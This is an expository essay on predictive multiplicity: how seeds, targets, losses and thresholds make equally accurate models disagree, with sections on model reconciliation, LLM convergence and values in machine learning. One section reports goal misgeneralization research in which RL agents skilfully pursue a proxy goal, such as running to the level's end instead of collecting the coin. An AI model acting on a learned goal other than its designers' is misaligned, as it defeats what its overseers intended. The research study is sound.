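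Few developers can afford to train a large model repeatedly. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one set of ten models with 7 billion parameters, whose intermediate versions are not public. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The standard model's score on a grammar test varied by 1.6 points across seeds, more than the effect of the training method under study. On other kinds of task, the method's effect was in the same direction with every seed. On this evidence, a developer who retrained a much larger model could expect similar average scores, but it is much less certain that the new model would behave the same way on rare subjects or in conditions that the tests don't cover.

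### The coin at the end of the level

For systems that act, the ordinary test can fail to show what goal the system has learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that learned to reach the coin would earn the same reward as one that learned to reach the end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

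Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, which means that in new conditions an agent keeps its skills but earns little reward because it acts as if it had a different goal. The reward was correct. An agent with a badly chosen reward scores well while doing something its designer didn't want, but this agent scored badly on the reward it was trained on. The training levels also fit the designer's purpose, since an agent that went for the coin would have earned full reward there too.

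Success rates can be misleading even in the new conditions, because an agent can get the coin without pursuing it. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way got the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels. A baseline agent, used to measure how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.5%. The small difference could be due to the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

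More varied training levels largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. The agent kept heading for the top right corner until the area where the cheese could appear was quite large. In both games, the researchers knew which two goals they had to separate.

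The coin agents behaved the same way whatever the seed, although the training levels were consistent with either goal. The training method apparently favoured the goal that was easier to learn. So copies of a model that all fail in the same way don't prove that the training data conflict with the intended use. D'Amour and colleagues likewise warn that changing only the seed underestimates how much a pipeline leaves undetermined.

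In other games the seed does matter. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It usually went for the gem, apparently preferring colour to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this in a simpler maze with 100 agents that differed only in their seed. Most also chose the gem over a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line while others still chose the gem.

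This seems to be because the agents receive each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow shows up in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line in the green channel would follow a green line, and one that used the red channel would not. If so, most of the agents had not learned the concept of "yellow" or of "line". Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to find a white line, and found some whose preferences no other agent shared. A developer who trained only a handful would probably never have seen such behaviour.

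Inferring an agent's goal from its performance is therefore risky. Full reward in training shows only that the agent's behaviour leads to the reward in those levels, and a failure elsewhere usually has several explanations. The coin agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by building levels with a wall that the agent could walk through, and it did so all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

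Langosco and colleagues test for goals more formally by asking whether an agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some goal or following a fixed rule without one. In a small grid world, this method correctly classed an agent that went to the goal's old position as goal-directed and an agent that got stuck as not goal-directed. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The method also can't establish whether the agent has the wrong goal, because that depends on what the designer wanted. For example, training only on yellow lines doesn't determine whether colour or shape matters, so going to the yellow gem is a mistake only if the designer wanted lines.

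## Whether a single best model exists in principle

In theory, almost any prediction task has a best model, and that model is easy to define. Ties between the models that developers have trained don't rule this out, because there may be a better one that nobody has built yet.

Suppose the bank could observe every borrower it will ever have, and grouped together those with the same income, debts and years in the job. The Bayes-optimal predictor gives each borrower a default probability equal to their group's default rate, so if 30% of a group default, everyone in it gets 0.3. In symbols, f\*(x) = Pr(y = 1 | x), where x is the borrower's record and y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. If the bank needs a yes-or-no prediction, the optimal one is the more likely outcome, which for this group is repayment.

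To see why nothing can beat this predictor, take the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Its average is called the Brier score, and lower is better. If a share p of the group defaults and a model gives the group a probability of q, its expected squared error there is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is noise that no model can remove. For the group with 30% defaults, it is 0.21. The second term is zero only if q equals p. The same is true of every group, so exactly one predictor has the lowest error for the whole population. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, use this to justify choosing between models by squared error, since if the data show that one model has a lower error than another, the model with the higher error can't be giving the true probabilities.

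A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. On average, a forecaster gets the best score by stating the true probability, and if every other probability scores worse, the rule is strictly proper. Squared error and the logarithmic loss common in training are both strictly proper, so the true probability is the best prediction under either. Absolute error isn't proper. In the group with 30% defaults, a prediction of 0.3 has an average absolute error of 0.42 and a prediction of 0 has 0.30, so a forecaster would do better by claiming that nobody will default. When the score is the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, every probability below 0.5 counts as the same prediction.

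In this form, step 1 of the argument is true. For given inputs, a given outcome and a given population, one predictor is best under any strictly proper score, though somebody still has to choose the outcome and the score. That predictor is hard to find because most combinations of income, debts and years in the job appear once or not at all in the bank's 10,000 records.

### How models behave near the optimum

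Black and colleagues prove that models must agree more as they approach the optimum. Their theorem assumes that each applicant's true probability of the outcome differs from 50% by more than some positive amount c. Suppose the optimal predictor errs on a share R of cases, and every model in a set errs on a share L. On average, two of these models then disagree on at most (L − R)/c of the cases. Each departure from the optimal prediction adds at least 2c to the expected number of errors, so a model that makes few more errors than the optimal predictor can't disagree with it often.

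If c is 0.2 and the optimal predictor errs on 10% of applicants, two models that each err on 12% can disagree about at most 10% of applicants. For models that err on 11%, the limit is 5%. If c is 0.05, the limit for models that err on 12% rises to 40%, which is no help because two such models can't disagree about more than 24% anyway. So the theorem is of little use for outcomes such as reoffending, where many people's true probability may be close to 50%.

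A second theorem supports Black and colleagues' argument that more flexible models can be more accurate and still disagree more. Variance, V, is the average rate at which a model's prediction for an applicant differs from the one most models in the set give. The average disagreement between two models always lies between V/2 and 2V, so disagreement can rise with variance even while errors fall. The two theorems are compatible because disagreement must be zero at the optimum but can grow as models approach it. Black and colleagues think that real models are far enough from the optimum for this to happen.

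### Using a disagreement to improve both models

Roth and colleagues argue that a developer can always use a large disagreement between two models to improve at least one of them. Suppose that models A and B agree on all but a tenth of the population. For that tenth, A gives a probability of 0.7 and B gives 0.3, and the outcome occurs half the time. Both are off by 0.2, so their squared errors are equal. But the group is large enough for a developer to measure how often the outcome occurs in it. Correcting either model to 0.5 lowers its squared error within the group from 0.29 to 0.25, and its error over the whole population by 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.004.

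Their algorithm, Reconcile, does this repeatedly. The two parties first choose ε, the smallest difference between predictions that they care about (unrelated to the margin of a Rashomon set), and α, the share of people they are willing to leave in dispute. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find everybody for whom the two predictions differ by more than ε. If they make up less than a share α of the population, stop.
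2. Split them into those who get the higher prediction from the first model and those who get it from the second.
3. In both groups, compare each model's average prediction with how often the outcome occurred. Choose the group and model for which the group's share of the population, times the square of the gap, is largest.
4. Shift that model's predictions for everybody in the group by the size of the gap, so that they are right on average, and return to step 1.

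When ε is 0.1, the example takes two rounds. The first round moves one model to 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.2, and the second moves the other model.

The process must end after a limited number of rounds. As long as at least a share α of people are in dispute, one of the two groups contains at least α/2 of the population. The models' average predictions for that group are more than ε apart, so at least one of them is ε/2 or more away from the true frequency. Correcting that model lowers its squared error by at least (α/2)(ε/2)², or αε²/8. Because the algorithm rounds its corrections, the reduction can be smaller, but it is still at least αε²/16. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the number of rounds is at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two models' initial squared errors. If α is 5%, ε is 0.2 and both errors start at 0.2, the limit is 3,200 rounds.

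Roth and colleagues conclude that when two equally accurate models differ substantially, at least one can be improved. In their view, predictive multiplicity arises because developers search within a restricted class, such as linear rules, while Reconcile can produce a model outside that class. The linear rules that each got 75 of 100 cases right illustrate this. The outcome was positive when exactly one of two features was present. One of the rules fails only when neither feature is present, and another fails only when both are. Reconcile corrects each rule on the 25 cases it gets wrong, and after two rounds both get all 100 right, which no linear rule can do.

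The corrections need fresh data that neither party used for training. The guarantee requires about 1/(α³ε²) records, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or 100,000 if α and ε are both 0.1. That is ten times as many as the bank has, but Roth and colleagues consider it remarkably few because the number doesn't depend on how complex the models are or how many inputs they use.

### Reconciling models on real data

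In practice, much less data is enough. In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran Reconcile 4,517 times on five datasets, including COMPAS records and German credit data. They paired models that were of different types or were trained on separate records or features. The squared errors of the two models in each pair were within 0.05 of each other, but their predictions differed by more than 0.2 for at least 5% of people. Every run ended within seven rounds, while the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. Errors generally fell, and disagreement on the test data nearly always dropped to zero.

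That zero refers only to differences above 0.2. Two models that give an applicant probabilities of 0.41 and 0.59 would count as agreeing, even though the two fall on opposite sides of a cut-off of 0.5. Behzad and colleagues mention an extension by Du, Ngo and Wu that also makes the models agree on the best action.

With more than two models, the result depends on the order in which they are reconciled. Behzad and colleagues reconciled two models, kept one, reconciled it with a third, and so on. On an income dataset, one order led to a final squared error of 0.155 and another to 0.146. Two banks with the same models and data could therefore arrive at different merged models. They could reconcile the merged models too, but the procedure only guarantees that their predictions will be similar, not that they will be optimal.

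Merging in this way did protect against bad models. When the researchers replaced members of a set with random predictors, two or three were enough to spoil a majority vote, while the reconciled model stayed accurate until no real model was left. Behzad and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart the errors of a poor model and a good one can be after reconciliation, but at the settings they used, that limit is 0.95 out of a possible 1, so the experiments are much better evidence than the theorem.

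Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, set a stricter threshold of 0.05 and used 25 models for each of four datasets. Their version starts with the pairs of models that disagree most and accepts a correction only if it lowers the error on held-out records. It reduced the rate of disagreement by 90.5% to 99.8%. Compared with averaging the 25 models, accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6%. Some of this agreement is built into the method, because each correction pulls a model towards the average prediction of the whole set as well as towards the observed outcomes.

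The method also can't detect an error that all the models share, since they don't disagree about it. Haghighat and colleagues therefore add a step that compares each model with the outcomes of similar people. This step brought predictions closer to those outcomes than reconciliation did, but it lowered accuracy on all four datasets when used alone. They measured closeness by absolute error, which rewards extreme predictions. Plain majority voting scored better on this measure than any of their methods.

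### Averaging many models

Averaging is a simpler remedy. The average of 0.7 and 0.3 is 0.5, so in the example with models A and B it achieves as much as Reconcile. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, build their analysis on an identity that holds for any two models:

error of the average = average of the two errors − D/4

Here, error means squared error and D is the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. In the example, D is 0.1 × 0.4², or 0.016, and a quarter of that is 0.004, as before. Step 1 follows from the identity. If two models have the same squared error but differ at all on the population, the average of their predictions has a lower squared error than either, so neither model was the best.

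Averaging works less well when one of the models is right. If the outcome had occurred for 70% of the disputed group, A's predictions would have been correct there. Reconcile would have changed only B's predictions, while the average would still have been 0.5. In Behzad and colleagues' comparison, repeated reconciliation had a lower squared error than majority voting or choosing models at random. But they used averaging for the one dataset with a numerical outcome, and there it did better than reconciliation.

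A person denied a loan by an averaged model could still object that another team would have averaged different models. Eaton and colleagues prove a limit on the expected difference. Suppose two teams independently train k models each, and each combines its models with the weights that give the lowest squared error. The expected value of D between the two combined models is at most four times the amount by which the error would fall if a team doubled k. If going from 50 to 100 models would lower the error from 0.150 to 0.149, D is at most 0.004 on average, a typical difference of about six percentage points. To limit D, a team can therefore keep doubling the number of models until the error stops falling.

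Eaton and colleagues prove a similar limit for neural networks. If doubling the size of the network would hardly lower the best achievable error, two networks that are close to the best for their size must give similar predictions. They assume that each network is nearly the best of its size for the whole population, which often isn't true of a flexible model trained on scarce data. Their result therefore need not contradict Black and colleagues' point that flexible models disagree more with one another. More flexibility is likely to increase disagreement when data are scarce and reduce it when they are plentiful.

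Error can also stop falling while it is still high. Eaton and colleagues imagine a training procedure that almost always produces useless models and very rarely a perfect one. Small ensembles would almost never include the perfect model, so two teams using them would get predictions that agree closely but are badly wrong.

### What agreement leaves open

Roth and colleagues state that Reconcile guarantees agreement but not truth. Another pair of the tied linear rules shows how rules can agree without being accurate. One rule fails only when neither feature is present, and the other fails only when the first feature is present alone. They disagree about the 50 cases where the second feature is absent, and the first rule predicts a positive outcome for all of them. Half of these outcomes are positive, so Reconcile moves both rules' predictions for these cases to 0.5 and stops. The rules now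 agree, although the two features determine every outcome exactly.

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* cites a finding that independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. If this held generally, a developer could estimate a model's error rate from how often such models disagree, without knowing any outcomes. The Catalan scoring rules are a counterexample because they disagreed far less often than they were wrong.

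In theory, enough testing would leave only one set of probabilities. Roth and colleagues cite a 1985 theorem by the statistician Philip Dawid, which shows that two forecasters must eventually approximately agree if their probabilities match the observed frequencies in every subset of cases that a computer could pick out. But the theorem applies only with unlimited data, and two such forecasters may still differ substantially on any finite dataset.

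The optimal predictor depends on the available inputs. Suppose the bank starts to record each borrower's employer, and this splits the group with 30% defaults into two halves, one with 10% defaults and one with 50%. The new optimal predictor replaces the prediction of 0.3 with 0.1 for the first half and 0.5 for the second, which lowers the group's mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.17. The old predictor is still optimal among those that don't use the employer.

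Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and colleagues give the example of Alice, whose insurer wants the probability that she will die within a year. The insurer could look up what share of 65-year-old women with high blood pressure die within a year, or it could also consider her weight, job or marital status. Each choice gives a different frequency, and the group of people who resemble Alice in every respect contains only Alice. The Bayes-optimal predictor uses everything the insurer has recorded, but someone must still decide what to record.

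Roth and colleagues reply that the parties should add any important detail that is missing, and that the guarantees will be the same however many details they record. This is a good answer for two parties who share the same records, but it doesn't settle which details are worth collecting when some cost money and others, such as medical histories, reduce privacy.

The parties also have to accept the same data and the same outcome. Reconcile can't resolve a dispute between a lender that counts one missed payment as default and a lender that counts six. Even after a successful run, the models still disagree about some people. Roth and colleagues discuss Kasey, one of the 1% for whom two reconciled models give different probabilities. They suggest passing such cases to a panel of experts or using whichever prediction is better for the person. This is practical when there are few such cases,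 but a programme that screens a million people would have 10,000 of them.

### Whether large language models are converging

If better models approach a single optimum, large language models should become more alike as they improve. The copies of Pythia that Fehlauer and colleagues compared became more alike on common words but not on rare ones. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a bolder claim, the Platonic representation hypothesis. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. According to the hypothesis, these representations grow more alike as networks get larger, even between a network trained on images and one trained on text, because they all approach the same statistical model of reality.

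Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that much of the evidence for this came from the way researchers measured similarity. When there are few test items, longer lists of numbers look more alike by chance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which favours deeper networks. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer matched, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above that level.

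After this correction, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which items were closest to a given item, but not in how far away those items were. Two networks might both place "wolf" among the nearest neighbours of "dog" and have little else in common. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures of overall and local similarity compare different things, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

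It is even less clear what the networks are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed answer, and that a representation depends on the input data as well as on the model. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of similarity recur reliably across independent runs. If so, at least some of the resemblance comes from how developers train the networks.

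Language models' answers are easier to compare than their representations. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

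Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If every question is equally hard, independent models would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them. If both models always get the same 80% of questions right and guess independently on the rest, with a 50% chance of being right, they would agree on 90%. Observed agreement of 90% would therefore look excessive under the first assumption and normal under the second.

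### Shared truth or shared training

Correlated errors can even be a sign that models are close to the optimum. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. It concludes that asking all three is only slightly more informative than asking one. This matters to anyone who wants independent opinions, but it doesn't show that the models are biased. Two optimal forecasters with the same information would always give the same probability. They would still make errors, because unlikely events sometimes happen, but their errors would be identical and so have a correlation of 1.

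Multiple-choice questions are a better test, because someone who knows the subject can usually get the right answer. Two models that choose the same wrong answer haven't converged on the truth, unless the answer key is mistaken. Mistaken keys and tempting wrong answers could explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding about accurate models, because most of the questions such models still get wrong may have one or the other. They can hardly explain why models from the same company share more errors, which points to common data or methods.

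Models can agree for reasons other than facts about the world, most clearly on tasks that have no correct response to converge on. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to such creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's responses did. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) also reports more agreement among models than among human readers, and only weak agreement between the models and the readers.

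Convergence among language models would also not show that their claims are true, because the models are trained to predict text. The optimal predictor of the next token gives the true probabilities of what people write, so it will reproduce a misconception that is common in the text. Models that approached this optimum would become more alike and still share the misconception.

Averaging can't remove errors of this kind. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, though the vote included weaker models, which may account for part of the gap. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. The paper cites this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers,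 but if each question had four options, 15 random guessers would include a right answer about as often (98.7% of the time).

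## How the measure of accuracy is chosen

Step 2 of the argument is that facts, not values, determine which model is the most accurate. So far, the problem has been that several models tie on one measure, and more data or a better model might break such a tie. But two developers may also measure accuracy differently and each find a different clear winner, a disagreement that breaking ties wouldn't settle.

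Research on model multiplicity mostly concerns models that perform equally well. In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 80 papers and noted that most studies define "equally good" by loss alone, although developers also choose how to evaluate models. They propose a definition under which models must score similarly on every measure in a list, with a separate margin for each, but someone still has to choose which measures to include.

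For a model like the bank's, a measure of accuracy depends on at least five decisions: which outcome to predict, which population to cover, which inputs to use, which loss function to apply, and what probability to set as the threshold for acting.

### The outcome to predict

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are limited, so the systems use commercial software to find the patients who need help most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used algorithm, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider enrolling anyone else above the 55th percentile.

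The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did not use race as an input, and its scores matched actual costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%.

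The scores did not reflect this difference because hospitals and insurers spent, on average, $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other causes, such as poor transport, inflexible jobs, discrimination and lower trust in doctors. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

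The costs themselves understated Black patients' needs, so predicting them more accurately would not have helped. To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same data in the same way. One predicted total costs, one avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and one how many chronic conditions would flare up. Each model also predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the total-cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, and the top 3% under the chronic-condition model accounted for 12.1%. But 14.1% of the total-cost model's top group were Black, compared with 26.7% of the chronic-condition model's.

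If the aim was to find the sickest patients, the developer made a factual mistake in choosing cost as the target, because data showed that cost was a poor measure of illness. But the programme was also meant to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost is a reasonable target for that purpose. Evidence can show which target serves a given aim, but not how much money it is worth spending to relieve illness. Replacing cost with a count of illnesses also requires a judgement, because a simple count gives a mild illness the same weight as a severe one.

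Developers may not notice that they are making a choice. Ganesh and colleagues call a choice conventional when a developer makes it out of convenience or habit, without knowing its effects. The choice to predict cost may have been conventional in this sense. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, it too measured accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

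### The harm done by each kind of error

Suppose two models screen 1,000 people for a disease that 100 of them have. Model A misses 40 of the 100 and raises 20 false alarms. Model B misses 10 but raises 60 false alarms. A makes 60 errors and B makes 70, so A is 94% accurate and B is 93% accurate.

Measuring accuracy by counting errors in this way involves a value judgement, because it treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is 40r + 20 from A and 10r + 60 from B, so B is better when r is more than about 1.33. If a false alarm leads to a second blood test and a miss leaves a cancer untreated, most people would put r far higher than that. If a positive result leads straight to risky surgery, some would put it lower. Testing the models on another million people would give more precise error rates but would not determine r.

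When a model gives probabilities, r determines the threshold for action. If somebody has the disease with probability p, treating them has an expected harm of 1 − p, measured in false alarms, and not treating them has an expected harm of rp. Treatment is therefore better when p is above 1/(1 + r). This threshold is 50% if r is 1, 43% if r is 1.33, and 10% if r is 9. When the bank counted a probability of 50% or more as a prediction of default, it assumed that refusing a customer who would have repaid and lending to one who would default were equally harmful.

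### The population, the inputs and the loss

The choice of population can reverse the ranking even if all errors count equally. Model A detects 60% of the people who are ill and wrongly flags 2.2% of those who are healthy. Model B detects 90% and wrongly flags 6.7%. If these rates stay the same at a clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, A makes about 98 errors per 1,000 patients and B about 73. B is more accurate wherever more than about 13% of patients are ill. A company that sells one model to many clinics has to decide how much weight to give each clinic. If it pools their records, the clinics with the most patients have the most influence.

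The choice of inputs also limits which model can be best, and a developer may leave out useful information for privacy, legal or fairness reasons.

The loss is a less obvious choice. Squared error and logarithmic loss have the same optimum, but they can rank imperfect models differently. For example, two models might predict defaults for two equally large groups of borrowers, with default rates of 5% and 50%. Model C gives the correct 5% for the first group but 40% for the second. Model D gives 0.1% for the first group and the correct 50% for the second. The table shows how much each model's error adds to the average loss in the group it misjudges.

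| | Added squared error | Added logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model C (40% instead of 50%) | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| Model D (0.1% instead of 5%) | 0.0024 | 0.148 |

D is better by squared error, and C is better by logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises near-certain predictions that turn out wrong. Squared error is equivalent to averaging the harm from errors over users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Logarithmic loss also averages this harm, but gives more weight to users with thresholds near 0 or 1, for whom one kind of error is far worse than the other.

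Developers often choose a loss function for technical reasons. *Values in Machine Learning* (Sterkenburg, 2025) describes an early network for reading handwritten digits. Its designers wanted few misreadings, but a count of misreadings doesn't change smoothly as the weights change, so it can't guide training. They used squared error instead. Sterkenburg notes that evidence did not force this choice, but leaves open whether such practical reasons belong with ethical and social values. Calling every technical shortcut a value choice is misleading, because ease of computation is not a judgement about who matters. But if a shortcut makes the model worse for some users than for others, the developer needs a further reason to accept that.

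### The argument from inductive risk

A defender of step 2 can reply that all these decisions belong to setting the problem, not to solving it. Scientists also have to choose which problems to work on, and that alone doesn't make their results depend on values. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, found this reply plausible and therefore looked for value judgements in the scientific method itself. The resulting argument concerns inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, weighed by the harm each error does:

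1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We would demand much stronger evidence for the first, because a mistake would be more serious. *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* (Johnson 2024) applies this argument to machine learning. For example, a system that recognises human shapes can be allowed more errors if it switches on an office light than if it helps a car avoid pedestrians.

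The philosopher Heather Douglas, who revived the argument in 2000, stresses that scientists often can't reduce both types of error at once. Model B, for example, has fewer misses than model A but more false alarms. A scientist who always used the customary 5% significance level to avoid weighing the errors would be letting custom determine how much risk is acceptable, and would apply the same standard to poisons as to belt buckles.

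Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non‑epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, offer as a counterexample a robot that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and interprets the results. They argue that only epistemic values, those concerned with truth, affect how it builds and tests hypotheses. But a robot that reports a hypothesis as confirmed needs a rule for when the evidence is sufficient, which its designers have to choose. Automation lets them make that judgement once, in advance, instead of in every experiment.

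Most philosophers who work on science and values agree with Rudner's conclusion. In *For Values in Science*, Brown (2024) describes a near consensus among them that value-free science is an untenable ideal, though defences of it still appear regularly.

### Publishing only probabilities

The best-known reply denies premise 1. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, grants that accepting a hypothesis would require a value judgement, but concludes that scientists neither accept nor reject hypotheses. Philosophers usually take this to mean that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Jeffrey was less confident about this proposal than this reading suggests, and Sterkenburg notes that he saw "great difficulties" in it. The proposal is still attractive because people can use the same hypothesis for many purposes, and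 no single standard of evidence suits them all.

Suppose that a developer follows this advice and publishes only calibrated probabilities for the 1,000 people in the screening example, and that model B flags everyone model A flags. The 80 people flagged by both models include 60 who are ill, so they get a probability of 75%. The 70 flagged only by B include 30 who are ill, so they get 43%. The other 850 include 10 who are ill, so they get 1.2%. A clinic that considers both errors equally bad will treat only the first 80, the same people A flags. A clinic that considers a miss twice as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 33%, so it will also treat the next 70 and thus everyone B flags. Jeffrey's reply therefore works for the threshold, since the developer doesn't need to know how either clinic weighs misses against false alarms.

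Calibration alone does not settle which probabilities to publish. A model that gives all 1,000 people a probability of 10% is also perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help decide whom to treat. To prefer the more informative model, the developer also needs a loss, which determines which inaccuracies matter most. A clinic that considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm will treat anyone whose probability is above about 1%. It will treat the 850 people if the model gives them 1.2%, but not if a slightly different model gives them 0.8%. This difference hardly affects the squared error, so a developer who selects models by squared error may choose one that is inaccurate near the clinic's threshold.

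The developer still chooses which outcome the model predicts, and users may not be able to undo that choice. The health-cost scores were well calibrated for costs, and doctors could consult patients' records before enrolling them. Yet 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3% that Obermeyer and colleagues would expect from random selection among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

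Rudner considered the suggestion that scientists should only report probabilities. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of p thereby accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgements. But a forecaster can state a probability without treating it as established, and can add a range of uncertainty. A developer who releases a model, however, does have to decide that its probabilities are reliable enough to use. An error of two percentage points may be harmless in an advertising system and serious in a cancer test, so this decision depends on the harm that mistakes would do.

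Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Part of Steele's case concerns how advisers have to communicate their results. For instance, a doctor with two minutes per patient might prefer the words "low risk" to a figure of 1.2%, but whoever chooses those words also has to choose a threshold for what counts as low.

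### The no-free-lunch theorems

In *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, Dotan (2020) makes the more radical argument that accuracy can't justify choosing one model over another without help from values, even when everybody agrees on how to measure it. The argument is based on the no-free-lunch theorems, which compare learning methods across all possible problems.

A small case shows how these theorems work. Three people apply for loans, and none has the same record as any past borrower. Each will either repay or default, so there are eight possible combinations of outcomes. If all eight are equally likely, any set of three predictions is correct for 1.5 applicants on average, so a method that assumes new borrowers will behave like similar past ones does no better than a method that assumes the opposite. The theorems extend this result to any number of unseen cases.

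In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan (2018) argues from a theorem that predictive accuracy can't favour one hypothesis over another unless we make assumptions about the problem. Simplicity and other traditional scientific virtues can't fill the gap, because we would first have to justify relying on them. According to Dotan, the natural candidates that remain are non-epistemic values, such as moral or social ones. Dotan finds arguing from a theorem attractive because the conclusion would apply to every field of science, and nobody could blame the role of values on human weakness or on politically charged topics.

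The weak point is the assumption that all combinations are equally likely. This amounts to treating each unseen outcome as the toss of a fair coin, which is more than an admission of ignorance. Under that assumption, the bank's model should have been right about roughly 1,000 of its 2,000 test loans, with a standard deviation of 22. It was right about 1,760, which is 34 standard deviations above the expected number. The strong version of Dotan's claim is that all hypotheses have the same expected accuracy. Sterkenburg objects that this version begs the question by assuming a world in which nobody can learn anything. Sikorski and Liu also deny that the theorems imply it.

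What counts as "equally likely" also depends on how the bank describes the outcomes. If it distinguishes only default and repayment, each gets a probability of one half. If it distinguishes default, late repayment and prompt repayment, default gets one third, although nothing about the borrowers has changed. Choosing one description is therefore an assumption about the problem.

A sceptic could answer that past success is no evidence about the next loan, since even after 2,000 good predictions the remaining combinations could be equally likely. This resembles David Hume's doubt about whether past experience can ever justify a prediction. Dotan maintains that the theorems raise a separate problem, while Sterkenburg thinks they only state more precisely the familiar point that data alone don't determine a general conclusion. Either way, moral values don't help much, because caring more about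 borrowers than about the bank's profits may be a good reason to change the threshold, but it doesn't make any forecast of repayment more likely to be true.

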